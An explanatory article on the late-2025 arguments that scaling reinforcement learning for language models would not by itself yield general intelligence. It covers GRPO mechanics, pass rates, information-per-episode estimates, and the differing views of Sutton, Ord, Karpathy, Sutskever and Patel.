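# The late-2025 claims that scaling reinforcement learning would not produce general intelligence

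## How language models are trained by reinforcement learning

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek build these models in stages. In the oldest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Since 2024 the companies have put a growing share of their computing power into a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Between September and December 2025 several prominent researchers and commentators, among them Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy, Toby Ord and Ilya Sutskever, argued publicly that ever more RL would not by itself produce general intelligence, a term they did not all use in the same sense.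 Much of the argument depends on how training uses these scores.

### Pre-training and scaling laws

A model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During pre-training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does the same at each position in the text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its best-known RL experiment, states that the underlying model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

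The loss measures a language model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model's loss is the average over a large sample of text. A scaling law is a formula that predicts this average from the size of the training run, and researchers get it by fitting a curve to many runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power ("compute"), as long as the other two are not in short supply. For parameters the exponent is 0.076, so each doubling multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or about 0.95. For compute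 it is 0.050, so using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89.

That is not much improvement for ten times the money. What impressed people was the regularity, since some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Still, a scaling law is a fit and not a theorem, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes plain. The textbook's version includes a floor below which the loss never falls:

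loss = floor + constant / C^α

Here C can stand for model size, data or compute, and α is the small exponent. Based on such fits, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter test model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of training compute.

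A scaling law of this kind predicts only loss, not the loss at which a model becomes able to prove a theorem or run an office. But it gave companies a reason to spend. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that companies loved the recipe as "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He also pointed out that the supply of text is finite.

### From a prompt to an update

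The RL at issue uses verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute by checking whether the final answer matches the answer key or whether code passes its tests. The best-documented method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1.

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The model writes a solution token by token, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so a second try at the same prompt comes out differently. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to the possible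 actions in each state.

An episode, also known as a rollout, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the scored result. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by RL alone, the company let each episode run to as many as 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of 512 episodes. Over the run's 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million episodes.

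A program then scores the model's answers. For a maths problem, the model has to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and the program compares it with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For a programming problem, the program runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness was hard to determine. R1-Zero also received some reward for laying out its answer in the required format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

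If the model makes eight attempts at one maths problem and two reach the right answer, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the advantage, which is +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The advantage measures how much better or worse an attempt did than the model's average attempt at that problem. GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Here that is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division, arguing that it gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

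The training program then goes through all eight attempts. For each token it works out which small change to the weights would make that token more likely, given everything before it, and multiplies this change by the advantage of the attempt. Leaving out some normalization, the update is

average over attempts of [ advantage × sum over tokens of the gradient of log(probability of the token) ]

where the gradient is the direction in which the weights must move for the probability to rise fastest. Methods of this type go by the name of policy gradient. Two brakes in GRPO, a limit on how much credit one update can take for changing a token's probability and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep any single batch from moving the weights too far.

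Every token in an attempt receives the same number. *DeepSeekMath* specifies this for the case where only the final result earns a reward, and *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) states it for right-or-wrong scoring. If a correct attempt is 4,000 tokens long, all 4,000 get +0.75, including the decisive idea, the commas and any wrong turn the model later corrected. In the six failures, the sound algebra gets −0.25 along with the mistake. The method can still work because helpful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so over many episodes their effects add up while much of the rest cancels out. One of the critics' main complaints is that a single score per attempt may teach the model too little.

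The calculation closely resembles the one used in pre-training, where every token of the training text in effect has a weight of +1. In RL, the model generates the text it is trained on, and the weights can be negative.

How strongly a problem moves the model depends on how the group of attempts splits:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Standard deviation | Correct, after division | Wrong, after division |
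|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none |

Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, when the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, the update for one problem is exactly that standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct attempts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. A problem therefore gets the most weight when half of the eight attempts are correct. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the division is undefined, the advantage is set to zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

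### Pass rate and value function

The pass rate is the probability that a model's attempt at a task succeeds. Two successes in eight attempts suggest a pass rate of 25%, although eight attempts give only a rough estimate. The term also means the average pass rate over a whole test. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, DeepSeek averaged the results of 64 attempts per question.

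Sampling is wasted when every attempt at a problem gets the same result, and how often this happens depends on the pass rate. With eight attempts, it happens about 10% of the time at a pass rate of 25%, 66% at 5% and 92% at 1%. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% on a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more problems until the batch is full. Another approach is to keep sampling a single problem until it has produced both a success and a failure. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), this takes an average of 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 attempts, where p is the pass rate, or about 4 attempts at 25%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. At a pass rate of zero, it never happens. Liu and colleagues conclude that RL cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer, which is one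 reason pre-training comes first.

A value function estimates, during an attempt, how well the attempt is going. Before the first token, the true value is the pass rate. After that, it should rise after a good step and fall after a bad one. In the conversation with Patel, Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows, before the game ends, that something went wrong. With a good value function, different tokens can receive different advantages, and a model that gives up on an unpromising approach after a thousand steps can learn from that choice immediately.

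Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a value function alongside the model. DeepSeek dropped the value function because it is usually a second network about as large as the model itself, which takes extra memory and compute, and because it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the end. Training it is harder still when the model revises itself along the way, because the first half of an attempt is then a poor guide to how it will end. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which amounts to estimating the value only at the starting point. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often uses far more attempts per prompt than older methods.

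DeepSeek's reasons may not be conclusive. In its own comparison on a small model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO. Sutskever called the doubt about learning such estimates a "lack of faith in deep learning" and expected value functions to come into use, if they had not already. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) expected the leading laboratories to keep using private variants of PPO. So although the rule that every token gets the same number holds for GRPO and its relatives, it is less certain for the largest commercial models.

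### The second thing to scale

OpenAI made the case for scaling RL in September 2024, when it released a preview of its model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the compute used for RL and with the time the model spent reasoning before it answered. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 contest, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but it said that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

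In January 2025, DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method that anyone with enough hardware could try, and many did. R1-Zero started from a pre-trained model and had no human-written solutions to imitate, and during RL its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. The finished R1 went through further stages, partly because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

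In June 2025, Patel and AJ described the laboratories' spending on RL as generally small compared with their spending on pre-training, and asked what prevented the two from being equal. In an interview later that year, Sutskever repeated talk on Twitter that companies already spent more on RL than on pre-training.

Researchers meanwhile looked for a scaling law for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) plotted pass rate against the logarithm of RL compute and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than the power law used for pre-training. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling that researchers have to estimate when fitting it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the levelling off usually appears only far beyond the compute available to most researchers. Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of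 compute fits about as well. In mathematics, both the line and the curve predicted results reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

Companies were moving large sums from pretraining, which had a long record of predictable improvement, to reinforcement learning, which had about a year of public results. Most of those results were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In the autumn of 2025, critics questioned whether scaling reinforcement learning further would be enough to reach general intelligence.

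## What each researcher claimed, and what they meant by general intelligence

Sutton, Ord, Karpathy, Sutskever and Patel made most of the arguments, and many people knew their views only from headlines. The five are more careful in the transcripts and essays, and they disagree on some basic points.

### The statements, September to December 2025

Sutton helped invent reinforcement learning, including the policy gradient methods described above, and won the 2024 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Patel titled their September interview *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, though Sutton never uses the words "dead end" in it. Sutton argues that a pre-trained model is the wrong base for later RL, which is what the laboratories use it for. He takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals, and he does not count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction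 changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right or wrong thing to say, and so no truth for the model's supposed knowledge to be about.

Patel objected that a language model with RL on top had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because a machine can compute what follows from a set of assumptions but has to learn from experience what follows from an action in the world. He also conceded that starting from human knowledge might not fail. He expected it to fail because, he said, people in earlier AI research who built in human knowledge became locked into it and lost to methods that made better use of computation. Sutton gave no dates, but he was sure that researchers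 would eventually work out how intelligence works and go on to reach superintelligence.

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made a narrower case in two essays. The first dates from September, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative posted it in October as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In it, Ord argued that an hour of RL gives a model far less information to learn from than an hour of pre-training. He then listed reasons to discount this, including that the available information limits how much a model can learn but doesn't measure how much it does learn, and that much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning. He acknowledged that his argument might "carry a lot less weight" than it first seemed to. He hypothesized that models would keep improving at whatever companies trained them on, with fewer unexpected gains elsewhere.

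The second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which Ord published on 20 October, is about the cost of scaling RL. Companies had multiplied their RL compute at little cost because they had started from almost nothing. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord thought one more such increase might still bring a jump in reasoning ability, but after that he saw "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Letting models reason for longer would still help, but companies would pay for it every time someone used the model. Ord worked from OpenAI charts that had no numbers on one axis, and he called part of the result an educated guess. Neither essay predicts when general intelligence will arrive.

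Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, spoke to Patel on 17 October. The decade in Patel's title, *AGI is still a decade away*, is how long Karpathy expected it would take to make AI agents work properly. He was responding to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. He used such agents daily and found them impressive, but said they lacked enough intelligence, the ability to use a computer, and lasting memory of what a user tells them. He called these problems "tractable" but difficult. Asked why ten years and not one or fifty, he cited about 15 years of watching other people's predictions and said that, averaging it out, it "just feels like a decade to me".

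Karpathy had just written nanochat, a compact program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from start to finish, and had found coding agents of little use for it because they kept trying to replace his unusual code with the standard version. He told Patel that models were not very good at code nobody had written before, and that this partly explained his longer timeline, because AI research consists of such code.

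Karpathy called RL "terrible" but said that everything before it was much worse, because earlier methods only imitated people. He credited RL with finding solutions that a person might never come up with, and he expected three to five more major changes to the training algorithms. He also guessed that in ten years the systems would still be giant neural networks trained by gradient descent. In a review of the year, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on 19 December, Karpathy described RL from verifiable rewards as the major new training stage of 2025, in which models develop strategies that look like reasoning.

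Sutskever's interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, appeared on 25 November. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* notes that he had earlier told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In the interview, he extended this doubt to current methods as a whole. He said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out". He then said that they would continue to improve but would still not be "it". He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

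"Peter out" and "continue to improve" are hard to reconcile. When Patel asked what stalling would look like, Sutskever described companies with very similar products and "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not much profit. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he then clarified on X that scaling current technology would keep bringing improvements and that progress would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He withdrew at most the words "peter out", so The Decoder overstated the change when its 28 November update said he had walked back his comments. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) had already attributed the position in his X post to him based on the interview alone, and the transcript supports that reading.

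Patel wrote two essays. In the first, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site on 17 November, he argued that RL is even less informative than comparisons like Ord's imply, but conceded that the little it does teach may be unusually valuable. In the second, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), published on 2 December, he noted that laboratories were paying to train models specially in web browsers, spreadsheets and other office tools. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they will not, general intelligence is not close. He accepted that for common skills such as using a browser, it is more efficient to train a model once than to have every copy learn separately. But he thought most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company, which nobody can train into a model beforehand. He expected human-level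 learning on the job in 5 to 10 years and general intelligence "in the next decade or two".

### Four claims that readers ran together

These statements contain at least four claims, which readers often treated as one: that progress will stop, that it will continue but fall short of general intelligence, that RL is an inefficient use of computing power, and that general intelligence is far off. A person can hold any of the last three without the other two.

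None of the five predicted that progress would stop. Ord came closest, and he was writing about one way of buying progress.

Inefficiency makes RL more expensive, but it limits what RL can do only when the money or electricity runs out. Sutskever treated inefficiency and limits as separate issues. He told Patel that a value function would make RL more efficient, but that anything one can do with a value function one can also do without it, more slowly. He thought current methods fall short because models generalize much worse than people. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* combines the two arguments. It cites the Twitter talk about RL spending that Sutskever had repeated as support for Ord's point about cost, though this talk is hearsay and adds little to Ord's evidence.

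Sutton did not share the complaint that RL is inefficient, at least as he understands RL. When Patel asked whether a reward carries enough information to teach someone a job, Sutton answered that an agent learns from everything it senses, of which the reward is a small but crucial part.

A decade sounds long mainly in comparison with the promises made in 2025. Patel thought one or two decades was astonishingly soon, and the subtitle of his December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site describes him as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". The claim that something is missing doesn't imply a date, since somebody might find the missing idea next year or in thirty years. Sutskever's upper figure is four times his lower one.

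| | Progress will stop | It will continue but fall short | RL is inefficient | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Not claimed | Yes, and other methods will overtake language models | Not his objection | None |
| Ord | Not claimed, but cheap gains from RL are nearly over | Suspected, as a loss of breadth | Yes | None |
| Karpathy | Not claimed | Yes, without several more changes to the algorithms | Yes | About 10 years |
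| Sutskever | Denied | Yes | Yes | 5 to 20 years |
| Patel | Not claimed | Yes, without learning on the job | Yes | 10 to 20 years |

### What they meant by general intelligence

The dates in the last column refer to different things. Karpathy had in mind an agent that one would treat "almost like an employee or an intern". His test is whether an employer would give the work to the agent or to a person. He told Patel he had always doubted that game-playing programs would lead to general intelligence, because he wanted something more like an accountant.

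Sutskever thought the term "general intelligence" had misled people. He said researchers began to speak of general AI in reaction to chess programs and other narrow systems. Pre-training then improved models at nearly everything at once, so people came to imagine a finished machine that could already do every job. By that standard, he told Patel, a human being is not a general intelligence, since a person lacks most knowledge and learns what is needed along the way. He would build something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and ignorant, and send it out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever agreed when Patel suggested that he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that can already do them all.

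Sutton wants to build an agent that experiences an unending stream of sensation, action and reward and changes its behaviour to get more reward. It has a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model of the world that predicts what an action will lead to. All of these keep learning, with no separate training phase. Language hardly matters in this account, and Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He would therefore count an artificial squirrel as a major success, even though it couldn't do human jobs such as accounting.

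Ord stressed breadth in the essay on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative site, though he did not formally define general intelligence. DeepMind's game-playing systems of the 2010s far surpassed people at the game they had trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training on text, by contrast, gave models some ability in everything people write about. Ord feared that shifting effort to RL would lose some of that breadth.

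Patel defined general intelligence by economic output, as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he admitted that his standard had changed. He said that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He defended the change by arguing that the model plainly had not done so, which meant that jobs involve more than he had realized.

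These differences affect which forecasts can be compared. Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years is for the learner, which might not be able to do any job when it is released. Patel's comparable forecast is 5 to 10 years for human-level learning on the job, so he was more optimistic than Sutskever on this point. Patel's forecast of 10 to 20 years is for a larger change, the automation of nearly all office work.

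### Sutton and Karpathy on imitation

The critics also disagreed about which part of training was at fault. Sutton favours reinforcement learning and objects to imitating text. Karpathy thinks imitating text was the necessary first step, and he doubts that people use reinforcement learning when they think.

Sutton's evidence comes from infants and animals. He told Patel that babies wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel objected, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that nobody in the Arctic can work out from first principles how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called this copying a small addition to trial and error.

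Karpathy had watched that interview and responded to it a few weeks later. He told Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so it must have inherited the skill from evolution. Companies cannot rerun evolution, he said, but they can train models to imitate people's writing from the internet. He called this a "crappy" substitute for evolution and said the resulting models are more like ghosts than animals. In his view, animals use reinforcement learning mostly for movement, and people do not use it for much of their problem-solving. He added that this was no reason for researchers to avoid reinforcement learning.

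The zebra example is weak evidence, since an inherited ability to run doesn't show how anyone learns algebra. Karpathy had a better argument from his own work. At OpenAI he had worked on Universe, a project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts from nothing and presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Companies later built such agents from language models, and the agents became far more competent. Sutton would presumably reply that a good learner does not need to wait for the final reward, but he pointed to no agent that had learned office work from scratch.

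Karpathy and Sutton disagree partly because they mean different things by "reinforcement learning". Karpathy was criticizing the single-score method that laboratories use on language models, while Sutton's version also has a value function and a model of the world. Both could agree that the current version is crude. They also partly agree about human knowledge. Patel objected that the genome is too small to hold the contents of a brain, so evolution must pass on mostly a way of learning rather than facts. Karpathy largely accepted this, but said that pre-training gives models both, and that the facts probably hold them back. He would like to remove most of the facts after pre-training and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up, whereas Sutton would not put them in at all.

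### The speakers' interests

Sutskever had the most at stake. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and had no product on the market. Such a company would benefit if progress now depended more on ideas than on having the biggest computers. He told Patel that it was pursuing a different technical approach but would not describe it, so outsiders cannot judge whether he has found what he thinks the others lack. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* guessed that he had no ideas his competitors did not also have. Sutskever had at least risked money on his view by turning down Meta's offer to buy the company.

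Sutton has spent his career on the approach he recommends. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he now estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, a much larger share than the phrase "dead end" suggests. Ord works at a university. Karpathy pointed out that the other side has interests too. He suspected that companies were overselling their agents, possibly to raise money, though he said he was not sure.

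Three of the main statements were answers to questions from Patel, who had already written in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that current models lack abilities a human worker has. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, summed up Patel's thesis as the claim that learning on the job is necessary, unsolved and a huge bottleneck. When Patel introduced the Sutton interview, he summarized Sutton's position in almost the same terms, although Sutton had put at least as much weight on goals. Patel also used the phrase "stalls out" in the Sutskever interview before Sutskever did.

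Patel also challenged the researchers he interviewed. He defended language models against Sutton for most of an hour, and he put Sutton's case to Karpathy. His sponsors had no obvious reason to like his conclusions, either. One of them, Labelbox, advertised RL training environments on the page of the Sutton interview, yet in December Patel said that if a human-like learner was really close, the whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes was "doomed".

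The five also followed one another's work. Patel asked Sutton one of Ord's questions and in December cited Ord's figures, Karpathy was partly responding to Sutton, and Sutskever credited Patel with arguing for continual learning. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be.

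## How much a model learns from one episode

Ord, Karpathy and Patel all complained that RL is inefficient. Ord and Patel put the complaint in terms of information, which they measured in bits. One bit is what somebody learns from the result of a fair coin toss. Their argument has three premises:

1. A score of pass or fail carries at most one bit.
2. A model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets that score.
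3. In pre-training, the model has something to learn from at every token.

They concluded that a model has far less to learn from an hour of RL than from an hour of pre-training.

### Patel's two formulas

In his November 2025 essay, Patel split the efficiency of training into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A sample is one token in pre-training and one whole episode in RL. Critics had already noticed that RL yields fewer samples per FLOP, since an episode can require more than a million times as much compute as a token. Patel wanted to draw attention to how much a model learns from each sample.

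Suppose that the right answer is a single token and that the model gives it a probability of p. In pre-training, the model sees the right answer, and the information it gains depends on how surprising that answer was:

−log p

In RL, the model makes a guess and finds out only whether the guess was right. On average, this gives

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the surprise of a pass multiplied by how often the model passes, and the second is the same for a fail. With logarithms in base 2, the results are in bits:

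| Pass rate p | Seeing the right answer | Learning only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The top row describes an untrained model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right token at least once. If the answer were ten tokens long, random guessing would succeed once in 10^50 attempts. No company could train a model from scratch this way, so RL needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often. R1-Zero's average pass rate on AIME was 15.6% before RL and later rose to 77.9%. A problem with the first pass rate yields 0.62 bits per attempt, and a problem with the second yields 0.76.

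Patel concluded that trainers should keep the pass rate near one half. They can give the model harder problems as it improves, or have it play against copies of itself, since a player wins about half its games against an equal. He added that a low pass rate makes training erratic as well as slow, because each rare success changes the weights sharply.

### Ord's estimate

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord started from the length of an episode. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from one step of pre-training, because that is how much information it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model knows how common each token is, it can learn only about 11 bits per step. For most of pre-training, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimated that this lowers the amount to about 3 bits.

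For RL, Ord noted that the first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and the May 2025 version about 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per episode, RL offers less than 0.0001 bits per token, and the rate is even lower for longer tasks. The evaluation organization METR let OpenAI's model o3 use about 16 million tokens, including those it read, on each task in one of its test suites. With that many tokens, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that o3 wrote a million of those tokens, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens written. He put RL's disadvantage at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

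Ord checked his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, which he took to have about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens of training text. At about 30 bits of storage per parameter, that also came to 3 bits per token. But a model cannot fill all its storage with knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites earlier research which found that networks store about 2 bits per parameter, which would lower Ord's figure to 0.2. Patel calculated 0.07 bits per token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Even at that rate, a model learns 700 times as much per token from pre-training as from reinforcement learning with episodes of 10,000 tokens, and 70,000 times as much as with episodes of a million.

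Ord conceded that his figures are upper limits, but he doubted that pre-training falls far enough below its limit to erase its advantage over reinforcement learning. If models learned only one bit from every million tokens of text, GPT-4 would have learned about ten million bits, a little over a megabyte. That seems too little for a model that can discuss most subjects people write about.

### Wrong turns inside successful attempts

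Karpathy's main complaint was that training doesn't separate the good steps in a successful attempt from the bad ones. He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem, of which three reach the right answer. Training then makes everything in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this was like "sucking supervision through a straw" and then spreading the result over the whole attempt. A person who had solved the problem, he argued, would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

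Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many decisions led to the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, points out that GRPO assigns credit only to whole attempts.

Karpathy fairly called the method noisy, but the noise is less of a problem than his example suggests. Much of it cancels out over many attempts, so wrong turns that lower the model's chance of success still become less likely. Training on a right-or-wrong score never discourages detours from which the model always recovers, though, because they don't lower the pass rate.

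The noise also seems to do less damage than theory predicts. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) tries to explain why GRPO, which has no value function, produced some of the best reasoning models, when classical theory predicts that such a method should fail on long tasks. The paper's explanation relies on attention, the mechanism that makes later tokens in a language model depend on earlier ones. When the training program calculates how to change the weights, some of the credit for later tokens flows back through the same connections. The paper shows this for a simplified model with continuous outputs, and argues that it holds approximately for real models, which choose separate tokens.

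### Errors in the comparison

A reader of Patel's essay objected that his formulas ignore how many answers are possible. If there are only two, finding out that one is wrong reveals that the other is right. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 1%. It will almost certainly guess the wrong one, and learning that the guess was wrong gives it the full 6.6 bits rather than 0.08. In that case RL and pre-training are equally informative.

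The objection is correct, but it matters little for the tasks at issue. A wrong guess among 100,000 tokens rules out only one of them, and a maths problem or programming task has vastly more possible solutions. The same reader's reasoning also makes RL look worse at high pass rates. RL's apparent advantage above 50% arises because one of Patel's formulas describes a single outcome and the other an average over outcomes. With averages on both sides, seeing the right answer is always at least as informative as learning whether a guess was right. Another reader worked through an example in which the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Seeing the answer provides 1.49 bits on average, and learning whether one guess was right provides 0.91.

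Several readers disputed a different step. Patel had argued that RL is informative only during a small part of a model's development, because going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much compute as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. He based this on the scaling laws for pre-training. But those laws describe loss, and readers replied that, if anything, the error rate falls by a constant factor with each such increase in compute. Going from 90% to 99% would then take as much compute as going from 0% to 90%, and models would spend much more of their development at pass rates where RL works well. Neither version follows from the scaling laws alone. The objection doesn't affect Patel's claim that RL is useless at very low pass rates, but his claim that it is informative only in a "tiny slice" at the end of training depends on an assumption he didn't establish.

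### Few bits, but relevant ones

Patel conceded that the few bits a model learns from RL may be unusually valuable, for two reasons. Internet text is only indirectly related to doing a job, and even when it explains how to do something, it usually leaves out the thinking that a model with its own peculiar strengths could use to notice and fix its mistakes. But he argued that these bits are available only once the model's pass rate is high enough.

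In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge built an argument against Ord and Patel around this concession. He had at first agreed with them, but RL's continuing success puzzled him. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes produces large gains in ten. Ten steps of the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero contain 5,120 episodes and so at most 5,120 bits. At 10,000 tokens per episode, they would total about 51 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained the underlying model.

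Millidge's explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to predict every token, while the score in RL measures exactly what the trainer wants. Most tokens have little to do with whether a solution works, so most of the information from pre-training is noise for someone who wants correct solutions. Patel had given an example that supports this. A model cannot learn to predict how the sentence "Bob's favorite color is" ends, yet pre-training adjusts the weights after every such sentence.

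Millidge also compared RL with training a model on the same kind of text, its own successful attempts, by having it imitate them token by token. By Ord's count, this should be far more efficient than RL because every token provides information. Millidge said that in practice it works less well.

Millidge called his account speculative, and it has a gap. Even if a score is entirely relevant to the task, GRPO spreads it over thousands of irrelevant tokens, so a single update contains plenty of noise. Large gains in ten steps are also not typical, since R1-Zero's run took 10,400 steps. Still, his account explains how so little information can change a model's performance so much, which a count of bits cannot explain.

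He accepted the rest of the case against RL. He thought RL could make a change that requires few bits but could never teach a model English from nothing. This is why companies now often add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and RL. In this stage, the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want, which raises its pass rate before RL begins. He also agreed with Ord that RL improves a model's performance on the tasks a company trains it on and does little for others. But he thought pre-training generalizes no further, and only seems to because internet text covers so many subjects.

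### How small a change is enough

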